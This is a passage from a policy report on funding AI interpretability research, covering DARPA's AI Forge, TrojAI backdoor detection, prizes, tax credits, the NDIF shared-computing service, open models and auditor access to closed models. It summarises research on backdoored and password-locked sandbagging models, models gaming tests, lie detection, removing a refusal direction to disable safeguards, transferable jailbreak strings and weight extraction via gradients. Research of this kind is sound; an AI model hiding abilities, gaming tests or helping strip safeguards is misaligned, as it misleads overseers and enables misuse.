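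GovSignals encourages teams to release their work under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and modify the code, and accepts equivalent licences with government approval. DARPA had already told universities unwilling to share their intellectual property not to respond. This is the programme's most useful rule for producing public goods. It also seems inconsistent with the restrictions on who can take part, because a foreign researcher who could not join a project can download its results.

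### Progress so far, and the size of the budget

DARPA gave universities three weeks to respond and received nearly 130 responses. In late August 2026 the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. A later version, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, lists challenges for a second cycle and gives October 23 as the date for publishing the next schedule. It lists no winners from the first cycle.

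The second list has two interpretability challenges: predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them. Checking the work of AI scientists now belongs to a new fourth subject, AI assurance, which makes the interpretability list more coherent. But interpretability accounts for two of the nine challenges, down from five of 15.

The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a reprint of a US defence department release, puts AI Forge at $40 million but gives no time period or breakdown by agency. At $1.5 million each, that would pay for 26 projects if none of the money went on computing or administration. About nine of them would be on interpretability if they followed the proportions of the first list, or about six if they followed those of the second. Six projects would cost $9 million, which is 6% of the $150 million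 that Goodfire raised in its latest round.

AI Forge may still be worthwhile because it can pay for tools that nobody will sell, whereas Goodfire's investors expect a return. But $9 million will not speed up the whole field unless the projects produce something that others build on, such as a shared test.

### One year or five

DARPA keeps its projects short because AI changes quickly. A five-year plan written in early 2024 might have committed a team to sparse autoencoders until 2029, but Google DeepMind's researchers lost confidence in them within about a year. Short projects let a funder drop a method when new evidence weakens the case for it.

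The same department also funds longer projects through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which awarded 20 teams a total of $150 million in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. The average award is $7.5 million over five years. That is $1.5 million a year, about the same as an AI Forge team receives, but for five times as long. Continued payment depends on progress. The programme received 451 initial papers for the 20 awards, a success rate of 4.4%.

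One of the projects, a $7.5 million effort led from Rutgers, overlaps with interpretability. It aims to combine machine learning with explicit rules so that a system can explain how it reaches its conclusions (Ventsias 2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*). DARPA's CLARA programme has a similar aim. It would build systems from neural networks and logical reasoning together, instead of attaching a reasoning component to a finished language model (Daigle 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). Both efforts focus on building new systems, so they will not help anyone understand the language models already in use.

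Research on medical science favours longer funding. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long awards and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on government grants with shorter cycles and closer review. The Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. Some of that difference may reflect the institute's selection of people it expects to do well, which the study tried to correct for but could not rule out without an experiment. Longer funding may also matter less in interpretability, where a researcher can test an idea on a language model in days.

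Short awards also make staffing difficult. A doctoral student needs about five years of support, and a postdoctoral researcher normally wants at least two. With a 12-month award, a university will mostly assign people it already employs, and may have to find them other work when the year ends. Teams can compete for more money every six months, but only if their work fits the new list of challenges. A funder could offer more stability and keep DARPA's ability to stop bad projects by awarding three years of money with a serious review after the first year.

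To fund new kinds of organisation, NSF has also announced $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, independent teams outside traditional institutions that receive money as they reach milestones. The announcement covers science in general, but the format would suit an interpretability nonprofit that cannot lead a project under AI Forge.

### What earlier programmes achieved

DARPA previously funded this subject through its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021 with about a dozen research teams. Awards were much larger than those in AI Forge; Oregon State University received $6.5 million over four years. Some teams built models that were easier to understand, others built explanations for existing models, and one studied the psychology of explanation.

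The programme tested its explanations on people. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, who helped run or support it, summarised the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021). Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and complicated explanations could overload users and make their performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. No single type of explanation worked for every user and task. The teams left a public collection of software and a good deal of knowledge about how to run such studies.

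Those results are better evidence about users than about models, because a person can find an explanation helpful even though it is false. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested saliency maps, a popular method that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model. When they replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, some kinds of map hardly changed, so those maps could not have been describing what the model had learned. The Explainable AI programme also came just before large language models became dominant, and it studied image classifiers and game-playing agents that were far simpler. A new programme would do well to copy its user studies and add experiments that check each explanation against the model.

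TrojAI, a programme from the US intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, had the narrower aim of detecting trojans in AI models. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign. IARPA paid teams to build detectors, and NIST tested them. In each round, NIST trained a large batch of models, about half of them with trojans. Teams could practise on some of the models, but NIST scored their detectors on others they had not seen. The work began with image classifiers and later extended to language models.

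Detectors often did well on the kinds of model they were developed on and much less well on new kinds, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped for a general scanner. The programme could establish this because an independent body kept the test models secret. NIST also published many of the models, which other researchers still use. So far, AI Forge has not described a common test like this. Its teams will demonstrate their results to the council that chose them, so outsiders may find it difficult to compare projects.

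The British equivalent is open to a wider range of applicants. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from the government, foundations and companies. It offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million for work on keeping AI systems safe and under control, and interpretability is one of several topics. Researchers in other countries can apply, and can request computing power from Amazon as well as money. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the new contributors, and the institute had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. It is too soon for results. Company contributions allow the public money to support more research, but they also mean that some firms whose models need independent scrutiny are helping to pay for it.

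China's National Natural Science Foundation started a major research plan on explainable and generalisable AI in 2022. Early calls offered about 800,000 yuan (roughly $110,000) over three years for exploratory projects and about 3 million yuan over four years for larger ones. Each project gets far less money than one in AI Forge but lasts three or four times as long. The plan covers basic theory and methods that combine data with human knowledge, so "explainable" has a broader meaning than in the American debate. The grantees publish separately and do not compete on a shared test, so it is hard to say what the plan has achieved overall.

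### Who chooses the questions

Most American public money for interpretability research comes through defence agencies. One advantage is that these agencies have hard problems, budgets and a reason to care whether an explanation is correct. Presenting interpretability as a defence matter also helped get it into the AI Action Plan. AI Forge's results are to be open, so a hospital or a bank could use a method that DARPA paid for.

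The disadvantage is the choice of topics. An officer wants to know why an agent took a particular action, while a regulator may be more worried that a commercial model behaves well only when it recognises a test. AI Forge's interpretability list covers the first concern much better than the second, although its control and robustness challenges mention agents that game their tests. The companies also influence the agenda. DARPA tells them that the programme is a way to gain credibility in national security and help shape how future AI systems are verified. They know the technology best, but they also have an interest in the standards used to judge their products.

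The US Air Force's experience suggests giving researchers more freedom. For years it awarded small-business research grants for solutions to narrowly specified problems. In 2018 it also began to run open competitions, in which firms proposed whatever they thought the Air Force could use. In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), Howell, Rathje and colleagues compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost in each kind of competition. Winning an open award increased a firm's chance of raising venture capital and of later selling to the military. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on either, though it made the firm more likely to win more conventional awards. Universities may respond differently from start-ups, but adding an open interpretability category to each AI Forge cycle would be a cheap experiment.

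### Prizes

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is the closest precedent for an interpretability prize. From 2023 to 2025, teams built systems that could find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, much as one side plants a flaw in an auditing game. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

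DARPA took on some of the competitors' risk by paying out more than two-thirds of the $29.5 million before the final. It gave seven small companies $1 million each to enter, seven finalists $2 million each, and the top three a combined $8.5 million. Staged payments like these would let university teams compete in an interpretability contest, but some of the money would go to teams that achieve little.

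It is less clear how much of the progress the competition caused. At the 2024 semi-final the systems found only 37% of the planted flaws, but the language models they relied on improved greatly over the following year, and AI companies were working on the same problem for their own reasons. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) offers cleaner evidence from a century of competitions run by the Royal Agricultural Society of England. The society chose many of its categories by fixed rotation, so it was not simply rewarding fields that were already popular. The paper found that prizes brought in many more entries and improved patent quality, that inventors were not just moving over from other projects, and that medals had a larger effect than money.

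An interpretability prize could work in a similar way. A public body such as NIST would train models, some with hidden objectives, and give teams full access to them. It would score teams on whether they identified the right models and on how well they explained what they found. The score would have to penalise false alarms, or a team could win by flagging every model. Each round would also need new kinds of flaw, because TrojAI's detectors struggled with kinds they had not been trained on. Even then, the results would only show that the winning method works on planted flaws.

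### Purchase commitments

In an advance market commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that does not yet exist or is not yet available in sufficient quantity. In the best-known case, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death in young children. Manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return received a subsidy that roughly doubled what they earned on early doses. The World Bank guaranteed the pledges, so manufacturers could build factories without worrying that a donor would back out.

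Kremer, Levin and Snyder review the outcome in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Manufacturers developed three vaccines under the scheme, and more than 150 million children received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. But the first vaccines were already in late development when the donors made their commitment, so the scheme is good evidence that a commitment can expand supply but much weaker evidence that it can cause a discovery.

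Interpretability is mostly at the discovery stage. Anthropic's monitors, which turn activations into text, come closest to a product, but its own team does not yet trust them as a primary line of defence. A government could still promise to pay $100,000 for each of the first 500 model audits, $50 million in total, to any supplier whose tool found at least half of the flaws in a secret test with few false alarms. Today's tools would not qualify, so the government would pay nothing until better ones were available.

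A purchase commitment would work only if the government had a test good enough to put in a contract and suppliers had permission to examine the models. A weak test would oblige the government to buy $50 million of poor audits, and the commitment cannot give suppliers access if developers refuse. Under the simpler "buyer of first resort" approach in the Federation of American Scientists memo, agencies would buy early interpretability platforms for their own use. They could at least run those platforms on open-weight models, and the orders would give suppliers experience with real users.

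### Tax credits

A tax credit needs no selection committee. Companies do the research they want and subtract part of the cost from their tax bill, but the government usually also pays for research that would have happened anyway.

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on interpretability, and a 20% tax credit persuades it to spend $110 million. The credit applies to the full amount, so the government pays $22 million for $10 million of added research, or $2.20 per added dollar. Funding twenty AI Forge projects at $1.5 million each would cost $30 million. Some of those projects might have gone ahead without grants, but the grants would still add more research per dollar than the credit as long as more than about 45% of the research they funded would not have happened otherwise.

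The result depends heavily on how much the company increases its research in response to the credit. Hall and Van Reenen reviewed the evidence on general research credits in *How Effective Are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?* (2000) and concluded that a dollar of credit produces about a dollar of added research. At that rate, the company in the example would have increased its spending to $125 million. A credit only for spending above last year's level would cost the government far less.

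| Measure | Public cost | Added research | Public cost per added dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty grants, all additional | $30 million | $30 million | $1.00 |
| Twenty grants, half additional | $30 million | $15 million | $2.00 |
| 20% credit on all spending, which rises from $100 million to $110 million | $22 million | $10 million | $2.20 |
| 20% credit on all spending, which rises from $100 million to $125 million | $25 million | $25 million | $1.00 |
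| 20% credit only on spending above $100 million, which rises to $110 million | $2 million | $10 million | $0.20 |

The last row overstates the lasting benefit. Under one common version of the US research credit, a company receives 14% of its research spending above half of its average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of spending earns 14 cents now, but it also raises that average, which reduces the company's credits by a total of 7 cents over the next three years, so the lasting incentive is half the official rate.

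A tax credit for interpretability would also require tax inspectors to recognise it. Finding the bad training data behind Claude's unexpected Russian answers was interpretability research, debugging and product improvement at once, and a company could reasonably label much of its ordinary engineering as interpretability. Relabelling is a problem even with tax breaks for research in general, a much easier category to police. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimated that when China gave tax cuts to firms that reported enough research spending, about 24% of the reported spending was other expenses relabelled as research.

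A credit also gives companies no reason to publish, and it most rewards commercially useful work, which needs the least help. It may do little for loss-making firms that owe no tax, including many AI start-ups. A government that still wanted to use the tax system could limit the credit to money that companies give to universities and nonprofits for open interpretability research. Inspectors could easily check these payments, and the research results would be public.

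### Crowding out and the supply of researchers

Even a well-aimed grant can fail to increase research if there are too few researchers to hire. If a university researcher costs $200,000 a year with overheads, a $1.5 million project can employ seven or eight people for a year, and twenty such projects can employ about 150. The survey entry *Reverse engineering* put the full-time workforce in its branch of the field at 100 to 200. Twenty new projects could not all find experienced staff in the same year, so they would have to train newcomers or hire from one another.

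Austan Goolsbee explained in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that part of any increase in public research funding goes to raising scientists' pay, because most research spending is on salaries and the number of scientists grows slowly. He calculated that estimates that leave this out may overstate the benefit of research spending by 30% to 50%. Higher pay also makes research more expensive for private employers, who may do less of it. The problem should be smaller for interpretability if AI agents continue to take over routine work, because more of the money can then buy computing, whose supply does not depend on the number of people with doctorates in the subject.

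Companies are the main competitors for trained people. They pay more and offer access to frontier models, which many researchers value as much as the salary. A grant programme may therefore train people who leave for Anthropic or Google DeepMind as soon as they can do useful work. Interpretability still gains, and company teams have produced much of its best work. But the public loses independent researchers who can check the companies' claims, and teachers for the next group of students. DARPA says it wants a freer exchange of people between universities, companies and government, but AI Forge's rules include no measures to bring researchers back from companies.

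The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* proposes a fellowship to maintain a supply of technical talent. Researchers would find it easier to accept a university post with several years of guaranteed support than one tied to a 12-month project. A fellowship cannot match company salaries across the whole field, but at $200,000 a year each, $30 million would support 50 fellows for three years. That would make a noticeable difference to a field of this size, especially if the fellows could also work on the models that researchers now join companies to study.

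## Public computing and open models

A government can help researchers outside the AI companies study models without compelling any company to act. It can pay for shared computing and host or train open-weight models, which anyone may download, inspect and run.

Interpretability researchers need both public computing and open models. A university can't read the activations inside ChatGPT, however much hardware it has. Open weights alone don't help much, because the largest open models are far too big for a typical laboratory's machines.

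### How much hardware a large model needs

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 GB. Servers usually contain eight processors, which hold 640 GB in total if each has 80 GB of memory. Meta's engineers therefore ran the model on 16 processors in two machines, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

The table gives the minimum number of processors for models of different sizes. It assumes two bytes per weight and an illustrative rent of $2.50 per processor per hour.

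| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | 80 GB processors | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 | $22,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | $44,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | $241,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 70 | $1.5 million |

On these assumptions, renting the hardware to run Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, for a year costs about as much as the largest AI Forge award. Experiments need extra memory, so the actual cost would be higher, although compressed versions of a model need less memory. Few university groups could afford this, but a government could if many groups shared the model.

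Storage is the other problem. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and represents each token as 16,384 numbers at every layer, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). Saving one layer's activations takes about 33 kilobytes per token, or 33 terabytes for a billion tokens. Saving all 126 layers would take about 4,100 terabytes.

Some interpretability methods need very large recordings of a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced sparse autoencoders and related tools for the open Gemma 3 models. Making them involved storing about 110,000 terabytes of data, though the largest of these models has only 27 billion weights. The company published the tools, so other researchers don't have to repeat the work. A government could pay for similar tools for other open models.

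Hardware costs seem to affect which models researchers study. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers and measured the capability of the largest open model in each by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, although much better open models had become available. Some researchers probably chose small models because they are easier to understand, so cheaper computing would not change every project. The survey ends in 2024, and the researchers who conducted it built the service they offer as a remedy.

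### Running an experiment on a shared model

That service is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps open models loaded on a public supercomputer and runs researchers' experiments on them. An experiment goes through six steps:

1. The researcher writes the experiment in Python with a free library called NNsight. The code names points inside the model and specifies what to read or change there.
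2. NNsight does not run the code immediately. It records the instructions as a graph, which lists the operations and where each one connects to the model's own calculation.
3. The researcher tests the code on a small model, then changes one setting to send the graph to NDIF.
4. NDIF passes the graph to the chosen model. A model as large as Llama 3.1 405B is spread over many processors, so each of them receives the whole graph and applies it to its own part.
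5. The model processes the prompt, and the researcher's instructions run between its steps. They can copy activations, overwrite them or calculate something from them.
6. NDIF sends back only the results that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and uses three lines of code to set three neurons in one layer to a high value. The model then produces output with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". This is the same kind of experiment that changed Claude's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", but anyone with an NDIF account can repeat it.

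Running the code beside the model avoids moving huge amounts of data. At 60 megabytes a second, the network speed in one of the team's tests, 33 terabytes of activations would take more than six days to download. A researcher who only wants to know how strongly a feature affected an answer can have NDIF calculate that and return a single number.

Sharing a model also reduces the number of processors needed. On an ordinary supercomputer, each group reserves its own machines and loads its own copy of the model, so twenty groups that each put Llama 3.1 405B on 16 processors would need 320. With NDIF, they could share one copy on 16 processors, though they might have to wait their turn. Each researcher's changes apply only to that researcher's request, so they don't affect anyone else's results. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that Garçon, an earlier system inside Anthropic, could not safely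 share one copy among users, so each user needed a separate one.

In speed tests of NDIF, a standard experiment ran faster through the service than on a reserved machine for models with 3 billion or more weights. The largest model tested had 66 billion weights, so the results don't show how well the service performs with the very large models that most justify it.

### What NDIF's grant has paid for

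NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build NDIF and said the computing power would come from DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. NDIF's *The Fabric* now names Delta, another cluster at the same centre, as the source, and says researchers and teachers can use the service if they have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. People anywhere in the world can use the software on their own hardware.

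The models on NDIF's home page include Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator. On the same page, NDIF reports more than 100 participating universities and laboratories and over 1,000 research citations. Citations are a weak measure of use, since a paper can cite the software without running anything on it. A separate list of research that used NDIF has 32 papers.

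The $9 million grant works out to about $280,000 for each of the 32 papers so far. That overstates the cost of a paper, because the grant also supports free software, a browser-based tool and training through a network of 63 universities and colleges, and more papers should follow. Nobody has measured how many of the 32 projects would have gone ahead on smaller models. Still, a service that many groups can use looks like a better use of $9 million than six one-year interpretability projects, which is roughly what AI Forge might fund for the same amount.

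NDIF's main weakness is that open models are outgrowing its hardware. Kimi K3 needs about seven times as much memory as Llama 3.1 405B, so hardware that was adequate for the best open model of 2024 is too small for the best one now. A government could give NDIF an annual computing budget large enough to host the strongest open models, instead of a fixed initial grant.

### The March 2025 submission

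David Bau and three colleagues asked for sustained support of this kind when the White House was preparing its AI Action Plan. The others were Tom McGrath of Goodfire, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. Bau and colleagues made three recommendations:

- long-term funding for interpretability projects such as NDIF;
- a working group on interpretability at NIST;
- dedicated computing for interpretability from NSF and the departments of energy and defence, with priority for work on the internals of frontier systems.

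They compared interpretability to biochemistry, which spares drug companies from guessing at new medicines. To show that people can learn from a model's internals, they cited researchers who extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

They argued that Chinese AI was in the lead in the newest interpretability work because closed American models had pushed research on reasoning models towards DeepSeek R1. The submission gives no count of studies to support this, and the claim has been weaker since August 2025, when OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss reasoning models. These are less capable than its commercial models. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, scores about 141 on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, while GPT-5, released two days later, scores 150. Researchers who want the strongest open model still usually have to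 pick a Chinese one.

This doesn't obviously harm interpretability research, because a method developed on DeepSeek R1 can be as good as one developed on an American model, and researchers in any country can use it. But outsiders learn less about the models that most Americans use.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives US researchers and teachers computing power, data and models from government and private contributors. NSF started it as a pilot in January 2024. By its second anniversary it had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with contributions from 13 other federal agencies and 28 private organisations, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. By September 2026, NSF counted over 800 research projects.

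These figures show demand but not how much research the pilot caused. NSF says much of the research would otherwise have been difficult or impossible. The agency could test this claim by comparing applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed out, as Howell did with the Department of Energy's grants.

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes the centre's role as coordinating the contributors, building a single website for requesting resources, and training and supporting users. The award averages $7 million a year and pays for organisation, so researchers will still depend on other programmes and companies for processors.

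Interpretability is one of NAIRR's stated goals, but it competes with every other use of AI in science. NSF's second-anniversary page highlights five projects, including NDIF, which supports interpretability research. The other four are about farm pests, cancer treatment, the security of coding assistants and a simulator in which AI systems untie knots.

Reserving part of NAIRR's computing for interpretability would be simple and would need no new institution. The reserved share should probably go to shared services before individual projects, because ten groups loading the same model separately would use ten times as much memory to hold it as one shared copy would.

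### Paying for fully open models

The US government is also paying for new models. NSF has committed $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million to a project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Ai2 will train the models on scientific data and literature, and researchers can use them to analyse papers, write code, look for new materials and predict what proteins do.

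The project calls its models "fully open", which means more than open-weight. Ai2 has generally published its models' training data, code and intermediate versions along with the weights. For interpretability, the data may be the most valuable part. Anthropic could explain why Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian because it could search the training examples. An outsider who finds a similar fault in Kimi K3 has the weights but usually can't trace the fault to its source. Intermediate versions also let researchers see when a behaviour first appeared during training.

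Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology trained a language model called Apertus on a public supercomputer and published its weights, data and code in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights, so studying it takes relatively little computing power, but it is far smaller than the leading open models.

A government that cares mainly about interpretability should be careful about paying for another open model, because companies already release theirs for free and one more set of weights adds little. The stronger reasons to fund a public model are that it can come with full access to its training data, which is much rarer than open weights, and that it protects researchers if companies stop publishing their models. Ai2's project is meant to help scientists in other fields, but it will also benefit interpretability. Its budget is about 17 times NDIF's, so even a small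 share would fund a lot of interpretability work, such as recording the new models' activations or training shared tools for them.

### How far open models trail

Critics say open models are too far behind for researchers to learn from them about the systems that matter most. The gap depends on the test, but Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

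The gap is longer in some areas. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months for cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. By October, the estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

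Averages can also hide abilities that the open models lack altogether. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 and leading US models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best US models took full control of the program in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Researchers can't use an open model to study an ability it lacks. All these comparisons also start from a closed model's release, so they leave out the months when its developer was already using it.

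On the other hand, much of the best-known interpretability research used models that are weak by current standards. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was studied in both the Dallas experiment and the later auditing game, scores about 128 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores about 152. So open models are good enough to develop methods that would impress the leading company teams. They are much less suitable for investigating a new problem in a model that a company is about to release, since a comparable open model may arrive half a year too late.

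### Whether findings carry over

Even an open model that matches a closed model's ability may work differently inside. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared small models that had the same design and training data but started from different random numbers. Only 1% to 5% of their neurons consistently responded to the same inputs. Models from different companies differ much more in design and training data.

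Model size may also matter. Google DeepMind says that some behaviours emerge only in larger models, which is one reason it built tools for its 27-billion-weight version. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) found that many apparently sudden jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that the ability improved smoothly when scoring gave partial credit. If that is usually right, researchers can learn more from medium-sized models than Google DeepMind's view suggests.

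Some discoveries made on open models carry over to closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used the internals of small open models to find strings of text that made the models obey harmful requests. When they tried the same strings on closed models, the attack worked on Google's PaLM 2 in 66% of cases but on Claude 2 in only about 2%. Nobody could have predicted how serious the weakness was in each closed model without testing it.

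Interpretability methods seem to transfer between models better than particular findings do. Anthropic's activation-to-text tool also runs on several open models, and sparse autoencoders have worked, with similar limits, on models from many developers. A government can therefore expect public computing to produce better tools and better-trained people, but it should not treat a study of Kimi K3 as evidence about GPT-6 Astra until someone has repeated the experiment on that model.

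### Misuse

A developer can't take back an open-weight model once it is released. AISI notes that users can remove its safeguards, pass copies on and run them where nobody can monitor them. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose public release led to the spread of sexual images of children. The company that released it had no practical way to stop this.

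The danger grows as the models improve. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests. In one attempt out of ten it took over an entire simulated company network, although the network had no active defenders.

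Interpretability can also make misuse easier. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models and found one direction in each model's activations that controlled whether it refused a harmful request. Removing that direction largely stopped the refusals, without retraining. The finding helped researchers understand how shallow these safeguards were, but it also gave people a simple way to disable them in open models.

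These risks are a strong argument against publishing a dangerous new model, but a much weaker one against public computing. NDIF adds little danger by hosting Llama 3.1 405B because anyone could already download the weights. A criminal would be unlikely to choose a government-funded service that requires an account. The service should still monitor for misuse, since it gives free processing power to people who could not otherwise run such large models.

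Paying for new open models requires more caution, especially if they are trained on biological data, as scientific models may be. The funder could require tests for dangerous abilities before publication, and keep the weights private if a model fails. Researchers could still study that model through a service like NDIF. Such a service could in principle also host companies' closed models, if the companies agreed.

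## Access to the internals of closed models

Public computing doesn't give researchers access to the internals of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI and Anthropic decide which outsiders get that access, what they see and what they may publish. An access rule would take some of those decisions away from the companies.

A rule granting access to the internals of closed models should treat auditors and researchers separately. An auditor examines a particular company, for example to check whether it follows its own safety policy, and usually reports to the company or a regulator. A researcher chooses the question and publishes the methods and results, so others can build on them. Audits create demand for interpretability tools, but research access is more likely to produce new ones. Most laws and proposals so far cover only auditors.

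### What deeper access adds

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024. An auditor with black-box access has to guess which inputs will make a model misbehave. White-box access includes gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly, so the auditor can calculate what to try next. It also lets the auditor train the model a little further, which can bring out abilities that the model has but doesn't show when asked. An auditor who can test a model without its filters can tell whether the model itself is safe or the filters are hiding a problem.

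Experiments support the point about further training. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples was often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password.

Auditing games support the same conclusion. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the team that could only query the model failed in Anthropic's early game. The teams that succeeded had both the weights and the training data, so the weights alone may not explain the difference.

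### How much access an audit needs

Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure what each kind of help is worth. They built simulated auditors, each a small neural network called a probe, which received the information a real auditor might get and had to answer the audit question. They varied three resources:

- access, starting with the model's answer, then adding its numerical scores, then its hidden layers one at a time from the output inward;
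- data, meaning the number of queries the auditor could make;
- computing, meaning the size of the probe.

One study trained probes for each combination of an auditor's resources, such as the number of queries and how much of the model the auditor can see. It used models for which the right answer was known and recorded the best score for each combination. Combinations with equal scores form a curve. Where the curve slopes, an auditor can trade one resource for another, for instance by making more queries to compensate for seeing less of the model.

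| Audit task | Models | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Data and computing |
| Detect a developer who reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 per model | The first hidden layer the auditor could see |

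More data and computing also modestly improved lie detection. When the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lies absent from the training data, larger probes still improved the results, but more access did not always help. Auditors usually face unfamiliar kinds of lies too, since they can't know in advance how a model will lie.

The study has limits as a guide for drafting a law. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers. The largest probe had 200,000 weights, whereas Anthropic's activation-to-text tool needs two extra copies of the language model, so the results don't show how much computing an interpretability audit would require. The probes also only read activations and could not change them, as the experiment that replaced Texas with California did. Goyal and colleagues add that a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources.

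Still, the result on lies suggests that an auditor could do useful work with access to one hidden layer, which a company might agree to reveal even if it refuses to hand over its weights. A rule that offered only black-box or white-box access would exclude this compromise.

### Whether outsiders could steal the model

Companies object that access to activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct a model. They are right, because much of a language model's computation is multiplication by tables of weights. A layer multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table *W* to produce *y* = *Wx*. Someone who collects as many independent pairs of *x* and *y* as *x* has entries can put the inputs in a table *X* and the outputs in a table *Y*, and solve for the weights: *W* = *YX*⁻¹.

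Access to gradients can expose a model's weights even faster. To score a possible next word, the model multiplies its final activation by one row of weights. The gradient of that score with respect to the activation is that row, so a single request can reveal thousands of weights.

Outsiders can reconstruct parts of a closed model even through a public interface. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20, using information about word probabilities that any customer could buy. Charnock and colleagues list other risks. Evaluators who test a company's safety filters learn how to get past them, and those who work for several companies may carry trade knowledge from one to another.

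The simplest way to guard against theft of a model's weights is to limit how much data can leave. Suppose a closed model is the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with 810 GB of weights, and outsiders may download 1 GB a day. Copying it would take 810 days, by which time it would be badly out of date. Calculating the weights from activations would be no faster, because a table of weights with 16,384 rows and columns takes up 0.54 GB, while the inputs and outputs needed to calculate it take up 1.07 GB.

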